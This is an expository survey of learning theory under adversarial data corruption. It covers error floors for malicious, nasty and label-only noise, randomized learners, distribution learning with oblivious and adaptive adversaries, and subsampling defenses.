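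Noise makes rules harder to tell apart. At η = 0.4, the correct rule disagrees with 40 per cent of the labels, and a rule with 5 per cent error disagrees with 41 per cent. Distinguishing these two rules with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,300 examples, compared with about 60 when the labels are clean. The number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)² as η approaches one half. At one half, every label is a fair coin toss, so no amount of data helps.

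Efficient algorithms can often tolerate random label noise too. Kearns proved in 1998 that any class an efficient algorithm can learn from estimates of probabilities alone, without access to individual examples, can also be learned efficiently when labels are randomly flipped.

Random label flips are harmless in the long run because they are spread evenly across inputs, so the correct label stays in the majority at every input. An adversary with the same number of false labels can concentrate them on a few inputs, where they outnumber the correct ones.

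### The floor under malicious noise

Suppose two rules agree on one input, x₀, and disagree on another, x\*. One ninth of the clean inputs are x\*, the rest are x₀, and η is 0.1. In a sample of 1,000, the adversary controls about 100 examples, and about 100 of the 900 clean ones are copies of x\* with the correct label. The adversary makes each of its examples a copy of x\* with the wrong label. Whichever rule is correct, the learner sees about 800 copies of x₀, 100 copies of x\* labelled positive and 100 labelled negative.

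The same calculation works for other control rates. Let w be the share of clean inputs that are copies of x\*. Clean copies of x\* then make up (1 − η)w of the training set, and the adversary can add false copies up to a share of η. The two are equal when

w = η/(1 − η).

At this weight, both rules lead to the same distribution of training data. By the two-point argument, the learner is wrong at x\* at least half the time in one of the two cases, and whenever it is wrong, the error is w. So no learner that gives each input a fixed label can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), however much data it has. The argument uses this weight because a heavier x\* would keep its correct label in the majority, while a mistake at a lighter x\* would produce a smaller error.

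Kearns and Li call this the method of induced distributions. It needs only one suitable pair of rules, so it applies to almost every concept class of interest, from thresholds on a line to large neural networks.

ERM reaches this floor. When a sample contains n clean examples and k false ones, ERM's error rate on the clean ones is at most k/n. Here k is about ηm and n is about (1 − η)m, so the bound is about η/(1 − η). The adversary received a random subset of the examples, so the clean ones are still a fair sample. If the class has finite VC dimension and the sample is large enough, ERM's error on new inputs will be almost the same as its error on the clean examples.

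When the attacker controls 1 per cent of the training data, as in the dictionary attack, the error floor is also about 1 per cent. Legitimate mail was half of the total, so even if all of ERM's mistakes fell on it, ERM would misfile only about 2 per cent of it, far less than SpamBayes did. This assumes that some filter in the class sorts all the clean mail correctly and that there is enough data to find it.

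Discarding all examples with one label is a poor defence against malicious noise because the adversary can use either label, though it was a complete defence against the one-sided adversary in the threshold example. Kearns and Li proved strong limits on the noise rate that a learner can tolerate if it uses only positive or only negative examples, and showed that using both can raise that rate.

### A higher floor when the adversary picks the examples

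A nasty adversary can hide the correct label of a more common input. Suppose x\* now makes up a fraction 2η of the clean inputs. With η = 0.1, a clean sample of 1,000 contains about 200 copies of x\*, all correctly labelled. The adversary flips 100 of those labels, leaving about 100 positive and 100 negative copies whichever rule is correct. A learner that gives x\* a fixed label therefore risks an error of 2η, or 0.20.

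Each flip removes a correct copy of x\* and adds a false one. A malicious adversary can also add false copies, but most of the clean examples he removes are copies of x₀, which doesn't help him.

The attack doesn't change any inputs, so the floor of 2η also applies to nasty classification noise. An agnostic adversary can produce the same floor with a function that labels x\* by a fair coin toss and every other input correctly, since this function disagrees with the correct rule on only the permitted fraction η of inputs. An adversary who can only change labels therefore does more harm than a malicious one who can write whatever he likes, because he chooses where the false labels go. At η = 0.1, the error floors are 0.20 and 0.111 respectively.

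ERM's 2η bound follows from counting its mistakes on the original clean sample. The correct rule disagrees with at most ηm examples in the corrupted sample, so ERM's rule does too. Restoring the ηm examples that the adversary changed adds at most ηm mistakes, for a total of at most 2ηm. The count has to use the original sample because the examples that the adversary left alone are no longer a fair sample.

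This floor applies to error measured against the correct rule, which is the error that matters to someone defending against poisoning. Other work on agnostic learning may seem to contradict it because many researchers measure error against the corrupted labels instead, as Blanc (2026) points out in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. Under that measure, ERM reaches an error of about η, because the correct rule itself disagrees with about that fraction of the labels.

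### Two limits on tolerable malicious noise

We can also turn the floor around and ask how much malicious noise a learner can tolerate if it needs an error of at most ε. Setting η/(1 − η) equal to ε gives

η = ε/(1 + ε).

Learning to within an error of 1 per cent becomes impossible once the adversary controls slightly less than 1 per cent of the data. Valiant suggested in 1985 that learning might be "only feasible with very low error rates", and Kearns and Li regarded some of their results as formal support for his intuition.

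Later work gives a different limit, 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is almost twice as high when ε is small. The two limits apply to different kinds of learned rule. The lower one assumes that the rule gives every input a fixed label. The higher one allows a randomized hypothesis, which can answer "positive" with some probability and tosses a new coin for each prediction. At x\*, such a rule can answer positive half the time. Its error is then w/2 whichever of the two rules is correct, so the floor falls to

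½ · η/(1 − η).

Setting this equal to ε gives the higher limit. For an error of 5 per cent, a learner can tolerate a control rate of 4.8 per cent with fixed labels and 9.1 per cent with randomized ones.

The learner has to toss the coin anew for each prediction. If it tossed the coin only once, after training, and then always gave x\* the same label, its error would be 0 or w with equal probability. The average would still be w/2, but PAC learning requires low error with high probability, and this learner would fail with probability one half.

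Kearns and Li remarked that all of their results also hold for randomized rules. The limit ε/(1 + ε) must be an exception, at least when a single distribution generates all the inputs, because later researchers built randomized learners that tolerate more corruption than that.

Blanc gives two reasons for preferring the randomized floor. First, the adversary in the lower-bound proofs produces labels that look like coin tosses, so it seems arbitrary to forbid the learner to randomize its predictions. A weather forecaster who can give a 50 per cent chance of rain is more useful than one who must predict rain or sun. Second, the higher floor for fixed labels depends entirely on a single heavy input. If two rules disagree on many light inputs instead, the learner can choose a random label for each input in advance and keep it. About half of these labels will be right, so the error is close to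 that of the randomized rule. Choosing a threshold of 6 when the true one may be 5 or 7 has a similar effect, since it gets one of the two disputed inputs right either way.

Randomizing is less attractive if the heavy input is itself important. If x\* were a kind of message that a company receives every day, a randomized filter would lose half of those messages. Few users would call that accurate, even though it halves the worst-case loss.

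### How a learner can reach the randomized floor

The two-rule argument shows that no learner can get its error below ½ · η/(1 − η), but it doesn't show that any learner can reach this floor on a rich concept class. In 1999, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found one that does, but it needs more examples than there are possible inputs, so it can practically memorize the right answers. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, the lowest error they could achieve was 6/7 of the fixed-label floor, or 0.095 at η = 0.1. They asked whether a reasonable sample was enough to reach one half of the fixed-label floor, and thought the question would not be easy to answer.

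Blanc answered this question in April 2026 with a learner whose error comes within ε of the floor, using a number of examples proportional to d/ε². His construction starts with a way to score a randomized rule without knowing which examples are false.

Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let h(x) be a number between −1 and 1, so that the randomized rule answers +1 with probability (1 + h(x))/2. For every rule c in the concept class, define the loss

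ℓ(c, h) = average over examples (x, y) of [c(x)y · (2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y].

If c agrees with an example's label, the example's contribution to the loss is 2 − 2h(x)y, which is four times the probability that h gets the label wrong. If c disagrees with the label, the contribution is −2 regardless of h. The loss is therefore zero or less exactly when the expected number of mistakes h makes on the examples c gets right is at most half the number of examples c gets wrong.

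If h passes this test for every rule in the class, it passes for the correct rule, which gets all the clean examples right and at most ηm examples wrong. So h makes at most ηm/2 mistakes on the (1 − η)m clean examples, an error rate of at most ½ · η/(1 − η). The learner does not need to know which rule is correct or which examples are false.

To show that a single h can pass the test for all rules at once, Blanc treats the problem as a game in which one player picks h and the other picks c to maximize the loss. The loss is linear in h, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If we can find a good h for every probability distribution over c, then there is also a single h that is good against every c. This makes the problem much easier, because we can design h for a known mixture of rules.

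For a given mixture, let t be the average value of c(x) at some input. If 60 per cent of the mixture answers positive, for example, t is 0.2. Let h(x) be some function g(t) of this average. The average loss at an example with label y is then 2ty − g(t)(t + y). For this to be at most zero with either label, g has to satisfy

2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

The rule h has to give the majority answer more often than the mixture does, but not always. When 60 per cent of the mixture answers positive, h has to answer positive with a probability between 67 and 75 per cent. When 80 per cent does, the probability has to be at least 87.5 per cent.

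If 60 per cent of the mixture answers positive, using one rule drawn at random gives a positive answer 60 per cent of the time, which is too low. Always following the majority of the whole mixture gives a positive answer 100 per cent of the time, which is too high. Blanc's solution is to draw seven rules and take the majority of their answers. Near an even split, g has to rise exactly twice as fast as t. A majority of three rises 1.5 times as fast, a majority of five 1.875 times and a majority of seven about 2.19 times, so seven is the smallest odd number that is enough. To bring the slope down to exactly 2, the learned rule takes a majority of seven with probability 16/19 and uses a single randomly drawn rule otherwise. With the same 60 per cent majority, it answers positive about 69 per cent of the time, which is within the permitted range.

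The small number of rules in each vote also keeps the required sample small. The VC dimension of the class of all majorities of seven is within a constant factor of d, so low error on the clean examples still implies low error on new inputs. A sample proportional to d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, is enough if we accept 0.51 instead of 0.5 in the formula for the floor.

To find a suitable mixture, the learner starts with any rule in the class. It finds the rule c on which the current mixture h fails the test by the most, mixes some of c into h, and repeats. Each search is an ERM problem with weighted examples, and the process ends after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε.

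### Why the answer has to lie outside the concept class

ERM is a "proper" learner, meaning that it always outputs a rule from the concept class. A proper learner can reach the floors for fixed labels. For randomized hypotheses, the natural equivalent would be a learner that outputs a random mixture of rules from the class. Blanc proved that no such learner can reach the randomized floors, even when the VC dimension is 1 and data is unlimited.

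His counterexample is a class in which every rule labels exactly one input positive. With ten inputs, the class has ten rules. Suppose η = 0.1 and the learner sees a sample in which all ten inputs are equally common and every label is negative. If it must output a mixture of the ten rules, at least one rule has a weight of at most one tenth. That rule, say the one that labels input 7 positive, could be correct, because the clean inputs may be spread evenly over the other nine and the adversary may have inserted all the 7s with negative labels. Every other rule would then wrongly label one ninth of the clean inputs positive, so the mixture's error would be at least 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, while the randomized floor is 0.056.

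The obvious answer to this sample is to label every input negative. No single rule in the class does this, but a majority vote of any three different rules does, because each input is labelled negative by at least two of them. With label-only noise and uniformly distributed inputs, mixtures of rules from this class have an error of at least 2η(1 − η), which is 0.18 at η = 0.1, although other learners can reach 0.10.

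### Label-only noise needs a different learner

If the adversary changes only labels, the lowest error a randomized learner can guarantee is η. The coin toss at x\* already halves the error from 2η to η, and Blanc showed that a learner can match this for every class of finite VC dimension. The test for h is simpler here, requiring that h disagree with each rule c no more often than the training labels do. The correct rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the labels, so h disagrees with it on at most a fraction η of the inputs.

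The minimax theorem again lets us design h for a known mixture of rules, so h can follow the majority at each input. A rule drawn from the mixture is no more likely to disagree with the majority answer than with any other answer, including the training label. To approximate the vote of the whole mixture, the learner needs majorities of about 1/ε² rules instead of seven, and its sample size grows roughly in proportion to d/ε⁴. Blanc points out that for agnostic noise this test is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness that limits a predictor's average bias on each of many groups.

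ERM is optimal against all of these adversaries when the learner predicts fixed labels, so a defender doesn't need to know which one they face. But if learners can randomize their predictions, no single learner is optimal against both malicious and label-only noise. Suppose one input appears 200 times with a positive label and 100 times with a negative one in a sample of 1,000.

- If malicious noise at η = 0.1 produced the 100 negative copies, the input makes up 200 of the 900 clean examples and its correct label is positive. To reach the floor of 0.056, the learner has to answer positive at least 75 per cent of the time.
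- If label-only noise at η = 0.2 produced the 200 positive copies, the input makes up 30 per cent of the clean data and its correct label is negative. To reach the floor of 0.20, the learner can answer positive at most 67 per cent of the time.

The learner optimal for malicious noise is still a reasonable choice for a defender who doesn't know which type of noise to expect. Its error under label-only noise is at most 1.5η, lower than the 2η of any learner that outputs fixed labels.

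### Nasty noise and the value of knowing the inputs

Before Blanc's paper, the lowest error a randomized learner can guarantee under nasty noise was known only to lie between η and 2η. He found that it is 1.5η if the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs.

The malicious-noise learner achieves this without modification. It misclassifies at most ηm/2 of the examples the adversary left alone and, in the worst case, all ηm of the replaced originals, for a total of 1.5ηm mistakes out of m. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally how to convert any distribution-independent learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Substituting the minimum errors under malicious noise gives 2η for fixed labels and 1.5η for randomized ones.

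To prove that no learner does better, Blanc constructs a case where each replacement hurts the learner twice, through the example removed and the example added. Suppose η is 0.1, and two inputs, A and B, each make up about 10 per cent of the clean data. The remaining 80 per cent is spread over a very large number of inputs that each appear rarely, and the class contains a rule for every possible labelling of all these inputs. The adversary removes every copy of B and puts back a few with the wrong label, so that B looks like one of the rare inputs. He uses the remaining replacements to add wrongly labelled copies of A, until A has equal numbers of positive and negative labels.

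The learner can do no better than guess A's label at random, which adds 5 percentage points to its error. It cannot tell which of the apparently light inputs is B. Since almost all of their labels are correct, its best policy is to trust them, so it gets B wrong. That adds another 10 points, for a total error of 15 per cent. The proof gives a lower bound on the error of 1.5η minus a term proportional to 1/d, so the bound is close to 1.5η only for classes with a large VC dimension d.

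A learner given the distribution of inputs could detect that B was missing, because a sample of 1,000 should contain about 100 copies of B and this one would contain almost none. That would be good reason not to rely on B's few labels. The learner could reduce its error to 10 per cent by guessing each label for A and B with a fair coin.

Blanc turned this idea into a learner with an error of at most η + ε for any known distribution. For each rule c, it estimates the smallest share of examples that the adversary must have changed if c is correct. Counting the labels that disagree with c gives one lower bound, but it misses examples that the adversary removed. The learner therefore also considers many possible sets F of inputs and calculates

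(share of the sample where c is wrong or x is in F) − (share of clean inputs in F).

If c is correct and nobody has tampered with the sample, the two shares are about equal. Changing one example out of m can raise the first share by at most 1/m, so apart from sampling error, the difference is at most the fraction of examples the adversary changed. In the example above, taking F to be every input except B gives a difference of about 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the adversary's whole budget. In the full method, inputs can belong to F with some probability, and the estimate for c is the largest difference over all the sets considered. Blanc then uses the minimax theorem to show that there is a randomized rule whose error against each c is at most the estimate for that c.

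The learner can use a sample of roughly d/ε⁴ unlabelled inputs instead of a formula for the distribution, provided the adversary has not tampered with the sample. For nasty noise and randomized rules, knowing the distribution can reduce the error by up to a third.

### How the floors compare

The table gives the floors for a control rate of 10 per cent. They apply to classes rich enough for the constructions above, and the figure for nasty noise with unknown inputs also assumes a large VC dimension.

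| Adversary | Fixed labels | Randomized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 0.111 | ½ · η/(1 − η) = 0.056 |
| Label-only (agnostic or nasty classification) | 2η = 0.20 | η = 0.10 |
| Nasty, distribution of inputs unknown | 2η = 0.20 | 1.5η = 0.15 |
| Nasty, distribution of inputs known | 2η = 0.20 | η = 0.10 |

In the last row, the figure for fixed labels applies to a distribution with a heavy input. If every input is light, fixed labels do about as well as randomized ones.

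The fraction of corruption that makes accurate learning impossible depends on the accuracy required. With randomized answers and a target error of 5 per cent, the learner can tolerate a control rate of up to 9.1 per cent under malicious noise, 5 per cent under label-only noise and 3.3 per cent under nasty noise with an unknown distribution. Learning fails altogether when the lowest achievable error reaches one half, since a coin toss does as well without any training data. It reaches one half at a control rate of one third for nasty noise with an unknown distribution, and at a control rate of one half in the other adversarial models. Beyond these rates, a learner can succeed only under a weaker definition of success.

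The concept class has little effect on how much corruption a learner can tolerate. Blanc and colleagues note that, with unlimited computing time, a class is learnable to an error proportional to η under malicious or nasty noise exactly when its VC dimension is finite, which is also the condition for learning from clean data. A small amount of corruption therefore never makes a learnable class unlearnable. Thresholds on a line and a class with thousands of adjustable parameters have the same minimum error under malicious noise, although the second needs far more examples to get close to it. Getting close also requires finding the rule in the class that best fits the corrupted data, and for many classes the only known method is an exhaustive search that would take far too long.

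## Does it matter whether the adversary adds or removes examples, and whether it sees the data first?

A nasty adversary has two advantages over a malicious one. He chooses which clean examples to remove, and he sees the whole sample before he acts. To find out which advantage causes the harm, we have to vary separately what kind of change the adversary can make and whether he sees the sample first. An adaptive adversary looks at the sample before choosing his corruption, while an oblivious one fixes his corruption before the sample is drawn. An oblivious adversary may still know the learning algorithm and the data distribution.

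In classification, a learnable class remains learnable when an adversary adds or removes a few examples. The difference between adding and removing is much larger in distribution learning, a related task.

### Learning a distribution from samples

In distribution learning, the examples have no labels. The learner receives independent draws from an unknown distribution p in a known class and has to estimate p. The error is the total variation distance between the estimate and p, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A class is learnable if, for any ε > 0, some number of draws brings the error below ε with high probability for every p in the class.

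Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* that every learnable class of distributions is robustly learnable when an oblivious adversary only adds examples, but that some learnable classes are not when it removes them. An adversary that adds examples replaces a fraction η of the draws from the true distribution p with draws from a distribution it chooses. One that removes examples discards a part of p with total probability η, and the learner sees draws from what is left. Some error proportional to η is usually unavoidable, so a class counts as robustly learnable if a learner can guarantee an error of at most αη + ε for some constant α.

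Their learner for the first case works as follows:

1. It splits the sample at random into two parts.
2. It runs the ordinary learner, the one for clean data, on every subset of the first part. One of these subsets contains exactly the genuine draws, so at least one of the resulting candidates is close to p.
3. For each pair of candidates, it takes the set of values to which the first gives at least as much probability as the second. It then compares the probability that each candidate gives to each of these sets with the share of the second part that falls in the set. It outputs the candidate whose largest discrepancy is smallest.

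The added examples can shift each share by at most about η, so the good candidate has a discrepancy of about η. The winner's discrepancy from the data is no larger, so the winner is within about 2η of p. The algorithm is impractical, since a first part of only 100 draws has 2^100 subsets, but it shows that the data contain enough information to estimate p this closely.

The second step fails if the adversary removes examples, because no subset of the remaining draws is a complete sample from p. This matters most if the removed examples made the class learnable.

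### A class that depends on rare examples

The counterexample starts with the uniform distributions over all finite sets of whole numbers, a class too rich to learn. However many draws the learner takes, the set might be so large that no number appears twice. The learner then can't tell whether the draws come from the whole set or from some half of it, although these two distributions are 0.5 apart.

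Ben-David and colleagues make this class learnable by giving each distribution a rare value that no other distribution in the class produces. They call it an indicator element, and it works like a name tag. Each distribution in the new class has a finite set A and a whole number j. A draw is

- a fixed value shared by the whole class, with probability 1 − 1/j;
- a random member of A (marked with j), with probability 1/j − 1/g(j);
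- the name tag, which identifies both A and j, with probability 1/g(j).

The function g can be any function that grows faster than j itself, such as j².

On clean data, the learner outputs the distribution on the name tag if it sees one. Otherwise it guesses that every draw is the shared value. Suppose g(j) = j² and the target error is 0.1. If j is at least 10, the guess is within 0.1 of the truth. If j is less than 10, the name tag appears with a probability of more than 1 per cent on each draw, so 300 draws have a more than 95 per cent chance of including it.

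Suppose j is 1,000. The name tag then has a probability of one in a million, and if the adversary removes it, the learner is left with draws from a set that it cannot learn. Members of that set make up about a thousandth of the draws, and the proof shows that no learner can guarantee an error below about 1/8,000, which is 125 times the adversary's control rate. This ratio grows with j and reaches 125,000 at j = 1,000,000, so no constant α is large enough for the whole class.

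The error in this example is still small. With g(j) = j², guessing the shared value whenever the name tag is missing keeps the error to roughly the square root of η, so the class fails the definition only because the definition requires error proportional to η. The error can be much larger if g grows faster. If g(j) = 2^j, an adversary with a control rate of one in a million can remove the name tags for j = 20, which forces an error of about 0.6 per cent. Since g can grow as fast as we like, no single bound on the error that goes to zero with η holds for every learnable class.

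Classification avoids this problem because a PAC learner must work for every distribution of inputs. If an oblivious adversary removes a tenth of the inputs, the remaining data is a clean sample from another distribution. The learner does well on that distribution, so its error on the original one is at most about a tenth. A distribution learner lacks this guarantee because the remaining distribution may lie outside the class it was designed for.

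Ben-David and colleagues also proved that a class that stays learnable under removals stays learnable when the adversary both adds and removes examples, although the constant α may become larger. They found that a class is protected against either kind of change if, for every ε, there is a finite list of distributions such that each member of the class is within ε of one on the list. The learner can then skip the subsets and compare the listed distributions directly with the data, which works even if some of the data is missing. The class with name tags has no such list. Every class that is learnable under pure differential privacy has one. Pure differential privacy is a strict requirement that changing one example can change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Learnability under approximate differential privacy, a common weaker version, is not enough, because the class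 with name tags can be learned under it.

### Adding examples after seeing the sample

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) showed in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that additions can also defeat every learner for this class if the adversary sees the sample first. The adversary adds examples that falsely identify which distribution the sample came from.

Suppose the true set B is very large. The adversary looks at which members of B are in the sample, chooses a much smaller set B′ that contains all of them, and adds name tags for B′. If the true set is B′ instead, the adversary adds name tags for B. In both cases the learner sees name tags for both sets and a list of distinct numbers that belong to both, so it cannot tell which tags are genuine.

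An oblivious adversary has to choose B′ before the draws. Most of the numbers drawn from B would then fall outside B′ and expose the false tags.

The same idea works more generally. Suppose an adversary can make two cases look alike by removing the part of each sample that distinguishes them. To get the same effect by adding examples, Lechner and colleagues have the adversary keep that part and add what it would have removed in the other case. The adversary must see the sample to make the additions fit the rest of it, but does not need a larger budget.

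The table shows whether every learnable class of distributions stays learnable.

| | Oblivious adversary | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Only adds examples | Yes | No |
| Only removes examples | No | No |

### How a random subsample can replace secrecy

This table suggests that a defender should keep the training sample secret. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that, in most situations, collecting more data and randomly discarding most of it works just as well.

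Their theorem covers many kinds of corruption by assigning a cost to turning any example into any other. An adaptive adversary may change the sample in any way that has an average cost of at most 1 per example. An oblivious adversary changes the distribution instead, at an expected cost of at most 1. For nasty noise, every change has cost 1/η, so the adversary can change at most a fraction η of the examples. For label-only noise, changing a label has cost 1/η and changing an input has infinite cost. Removing an example means replacing it with a blank, which also has cost 1/η.

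Let r be the largest number of versions of any one example that the adversary can produce, including the original. Suppose a learner succeeds against the oblivious adversary with n examples. Blanc and Valiant's defender collects m examples, where m is proportional to

n⁴ (ln r)² / ε⁴,

and runs the same learner on n of them chosen at random. Against the adaptive adversary, the probability of success is then within ε of what it was against the oblivious one. If the original learner was fast, the new one is too.

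One task they study shows why a subsample helps. Suppose a learner must determine whether a collection contains 1,000,000 equally common items or only 500,000. A sample of 5,000 random draws should contain about 12 repeated pairs in the first case and 25 in the second. An oblivious adversary who removes 1 per cent of the distribution hardly changes these numbers. An adaptive adversary can delete 50 of the 5,000 draws, which is enough to break up every repeated pair and make the two cases look the same.

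If the learner collects a million draws, more than 360,000 of them will repeat an earlier draw even in the first case, and the adversary can delete only 10,000. If the learner then picks 5,000 of the remaining draws at random, they will contain almost as many repeated pairs as a clean sample would. The adversary could remove the repeats from any particular 5,000 draws, but it doesn't know which ones the learner will use.

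Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner estimating the number of items N to within a constant factor needs about √N draws when the removals are oblivious and about N when they are adaptive. Blanc and Valiant also cite a 2023 result by Canonne and colleagues, in which one problem requires n examples against oblivious additions and about n^(4/3) against adaptive ones. Both increases are much smaller than the fourth power in the theorem, which means at least 100 million examples, up to a constant factor, when n is 100.

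### Why the subsampling argument works

The proof has to show that a random subsample of the adaptive adversary's output looks like something an oblivious adversary could have produced, provided the oblivious adversary may choose its strategy at random. To see why the random choice is needed, suppose the clean data are fair coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, and the adversary can change half of them. An adaptive adversary can look at the sample and change every toss to the more common result. Any two examples then match, with both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. Independent draws from a single distribution can't behave this way, but an oblivious adversary can get the same result by tossing a coin beforehand to decide between "all 0s" and "all 1s". Choosing at random doesn't make the oblivious adversary stronger, since it could do at least as well by always using the more harmful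 option.

Blanc and Valiant prove that a random mixture of oblivious attacks can always imitate the subsample. They sort the possible corrupted samples into groups so that, within each group, a random subsample behaves like independent draws from a distribution the oblivious adversary is allowed to produce. Smaller groups make the draws closer to independent, but if there are too many groups, some will require larger changes than the oblivious adversary is allowed to make. In the extreme case, each group contains one sample, and the adversary would have to reproduce that sample's m values exactly, which generally takes larger changes than are allowed.

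To balance these requirements, they pick k examples of the corrupted sample at random and group all samples that agree on those k examples. They strengthen the pinning lemma, which says that once we know the values of a few variables, small sets of the others become almost independent. For n examples, k has to be about n² ln r/ε². The number of groups is then effectively r^k, and staying within the budget requires m to be about n² · k ln r/ε². Substituting for k gives the n⁴(ln r)²/ε⁴ in the theorem.

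The theorem also explains why a nasty adversary does more harm than a malicious one. Oblivious nasty noise, which can change any part of the distribution with total probability η, has essentially the same error floor as the adaptive version. The higher floor therefore comes from the power to choose what to replace, while seeing the sample only increases the amount of data the learner needs. The power to choose can matter even more for fast learners designed for one known distribution. Blanc and colleagues showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some classes such learners tolerate more malicious noise than nasty noise by an arbitrarily large factor.

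### Why the two results are compatible

Blanc and Valiant say that an adaptive adversary increases the sample size a learner needs by only a polynomial factor. Lechner and colleagues describe a class that is learnable when the additions are oblivious, but not when they are adaptive, however much data the learner has. The results differ because of the size of r, not the adversary's budget, which is a constant fraction of the data in both.

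An adversary who removes examples can only keep or delete each one, so r is 2 even if there are infinitely many possible examples. The theorem therefore applies fully to removals, consistent with the bottom row of the table, where the two answers are the same. An adversary who adds examples can insert any value, so r is the number of possible values. For the class with name tags, this number is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

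The false name tags also work only if the true set is so large that the sample contains no repeated numbers, so the adversary needs larger sets as the sample grows. If we limit j and allow only sets taken from a list of N numbers, there are about 2^N possible name tags for each j. This makes ln r roughly proportional to N, and the theorem gives a finite sample size that grows as N². With that much data, numbers repeat, and the learner can distinguish a large set from a small one without relying on the tags.

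Real data always has finite precision, and Blanc and Valiant point out that ln r is at most about the number of bits in an example, which is usually polynomial in n. Still, if an attacker can write any message of 1,000 bytes, (ln r)² is about 31 million. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived", and their result mainly shows that the sample size must depend in some way on the number of possible values.

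### Attackers who know very little

Even an oblivious adversary knows the true distribution. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) considers an attacker who knows only which family the distribution belongs to. This attacker adds examples without seeing the sample or knowing the algorithm. One of the paper's examples is a person who submits false data to an online service so that it can't work out their income or medical history.

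In their "mimic" attack, the false examples come from another member of the same family. The learner knows what fraction of the data is false, but not which distribution produced it. Suppose this fraction η is 0.4, and the learner has to distinguish two cases. In one, 60 per cent of the data comes from F₁ and 40 per cent from F₂, and in the other the shares are reversed. The resulting mixtures are much more alike than F₁ and F₂. For η between 0.25 and 0.5, the lower bound on the learner's error is the usual one for clean data, but with the sample size n reduced to

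n(1 − 2η)²/η.

At η = 0.4 this is n/10, even though 60 per cent of the examples are genuine. Once η reaches one half, the learner can no longer tell which distribution is genuine.

If the learner knows exactly how the attacker generates false data, the attacker can spread it evenly over all possible values. For data whose range has volume 1, this reduces the effective sample size to at most n(1 − η)²/η, where n is the total number of examples and η is the fraction that are false. This bound is smaller than the number of genuine examples only when η is above one half. At η = 0.8, it is 5 per cent of n, while 20 per cent of the examples are genuine.

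For η below one half, these lower bounds go to zero as the sample grows, so they show that a blind attacker can slow learning but do not establish an error floor. Beatson and colleagues note that the bounds may not be tight.

### When every added example is correct

In classification, an adversary who sees the sample can hurt the learner even if he never adds a false label. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies a "monotone adversary", who looks at n clean examples and then adds any correctly labeled examples he likes. He knows the correct rule and the distribution of inputs. The learner receives the combined examples in random order, and its error is measured, as usual, on fresh inputs from the original distribution.

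It might seem that extra correct examples could only help. For empirical risk minimization, they at least do no harm to the standard guarantee. The correct rule still makes no mistakes on the combined data, so ERM also picks a rule with no mistakes. That rule is correct on all n clean examples, and the usual bound for ERM applies. Its expected error is at most of order

d log(n/d)/n,

where d is the VC dimension, however many examples the adversary adds. His control rate can be arbitrarily close to 1. If he could add false labels, by contrast, learning would fail at a control rate of one half.

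On clean data, the best learners improve on ERM with an expected error of order d/n, without the extra factor of log(n/d), which is about 7 when d = 10 and n = 10,000. Larsen and colleagues showed that the adversary can take this advantage away from every type of learner known to have it.

One type of learner runs ERM on several subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Voting helps because rules trained on separate clean subsets are unlikely to make the same mistake, but the adversary can cause them to. In the proof, the inputs come from a collection just large enough for a clean sample to miss at least d of them about half the time. The class includes rules that are wrong on exactly d of these inputs. The domain also contains extra inputs that never occur naturally, one for each possible set of d ordinary inputs. The adversary finds d inputs missing from the sample and adds a few correctly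 labelled copies of the corresponding extra input.

When the training data contain this extra input, the ERM procedure in the proof chooses the rule that is wrong on exactly those d inputs. ERM is allowed to choose this rule because it makes no mistakes on the training data. Most of the subsets contain a copy of the extra input, so most of the votes are wrong on the same inputs, and the error is again of order d log(n/d)/n. A constant number of added examples is enough if each subset contains a fixed share of the data.

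A sensible programmer would not write an ERM procedure like that, so Larsen and colleagues gave a second proof in which ERM picks at random among all rules that make no mistakes on the data. They added a thousand near-copies of each bad rule to the class, so that a random choice almost always picks a bad one. This proof no longer needs an artificial learning algorithm, though it still relies on an artificial class.

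The other type of learner, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, can fail completely. To predict the label of a new input, it lists every way the class can label the training inputs and the new input together. It connects two labellings if they differ on exactly one input, then directs each connection so that as few as possible lead out of any one labelling. For a class of VC dimension d, at most d need to lead out of each labelling. If the class allows both labels for the new input given the training labels, the two possible labellings are connected, and the algorithm chooses the one the connection points to.

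For thresholds on a line, one version of this algorithm uses the smallest positive example as its threshold. If we take n + 1 examples and leave out each in turn, the learner misclassifies the one left out only if it is the smallest positive example. The new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples, so the expected error is at most 1/(n + 1). The same argument gives d/(n + 1) for other classes.

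This argument requires the new input to be interchangeable with the training inputs, which it isn't if the adversary chose his additions after seeing the clean examples but not the new input. Such additions still do no harm when the class is thresholds, because correct examples can only move the learner's threshold closer to the true one. But Larsen and colleagues constructed another class with a VC dimension of 1 in which n added examples force the algorithm's expected error to 1/4 for every n. Against an oblivious adversary, who chooses his additions before the clean examples are drawn, the algorithm's error stays at most d/(n + 1) no matter how many he adds.

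The best possible error against an adaptive monotone adversary is somewhere between d/n and d log(n/d)/n, but it is not known where. The lower bounds apply only to particular algorithms, and in all of the examples that produce them, a simple rule, the majority vote of the whole class, makes no errors. Subsampling doesn't close this gap either, because it increases the sample size by a polynomial factor and the gap is only logarithmic. These results concern average error. Larsen and colleagues note that the problem is much harder if the adversary knows which input the learner will have to label and can choose its correct examples accordingly.

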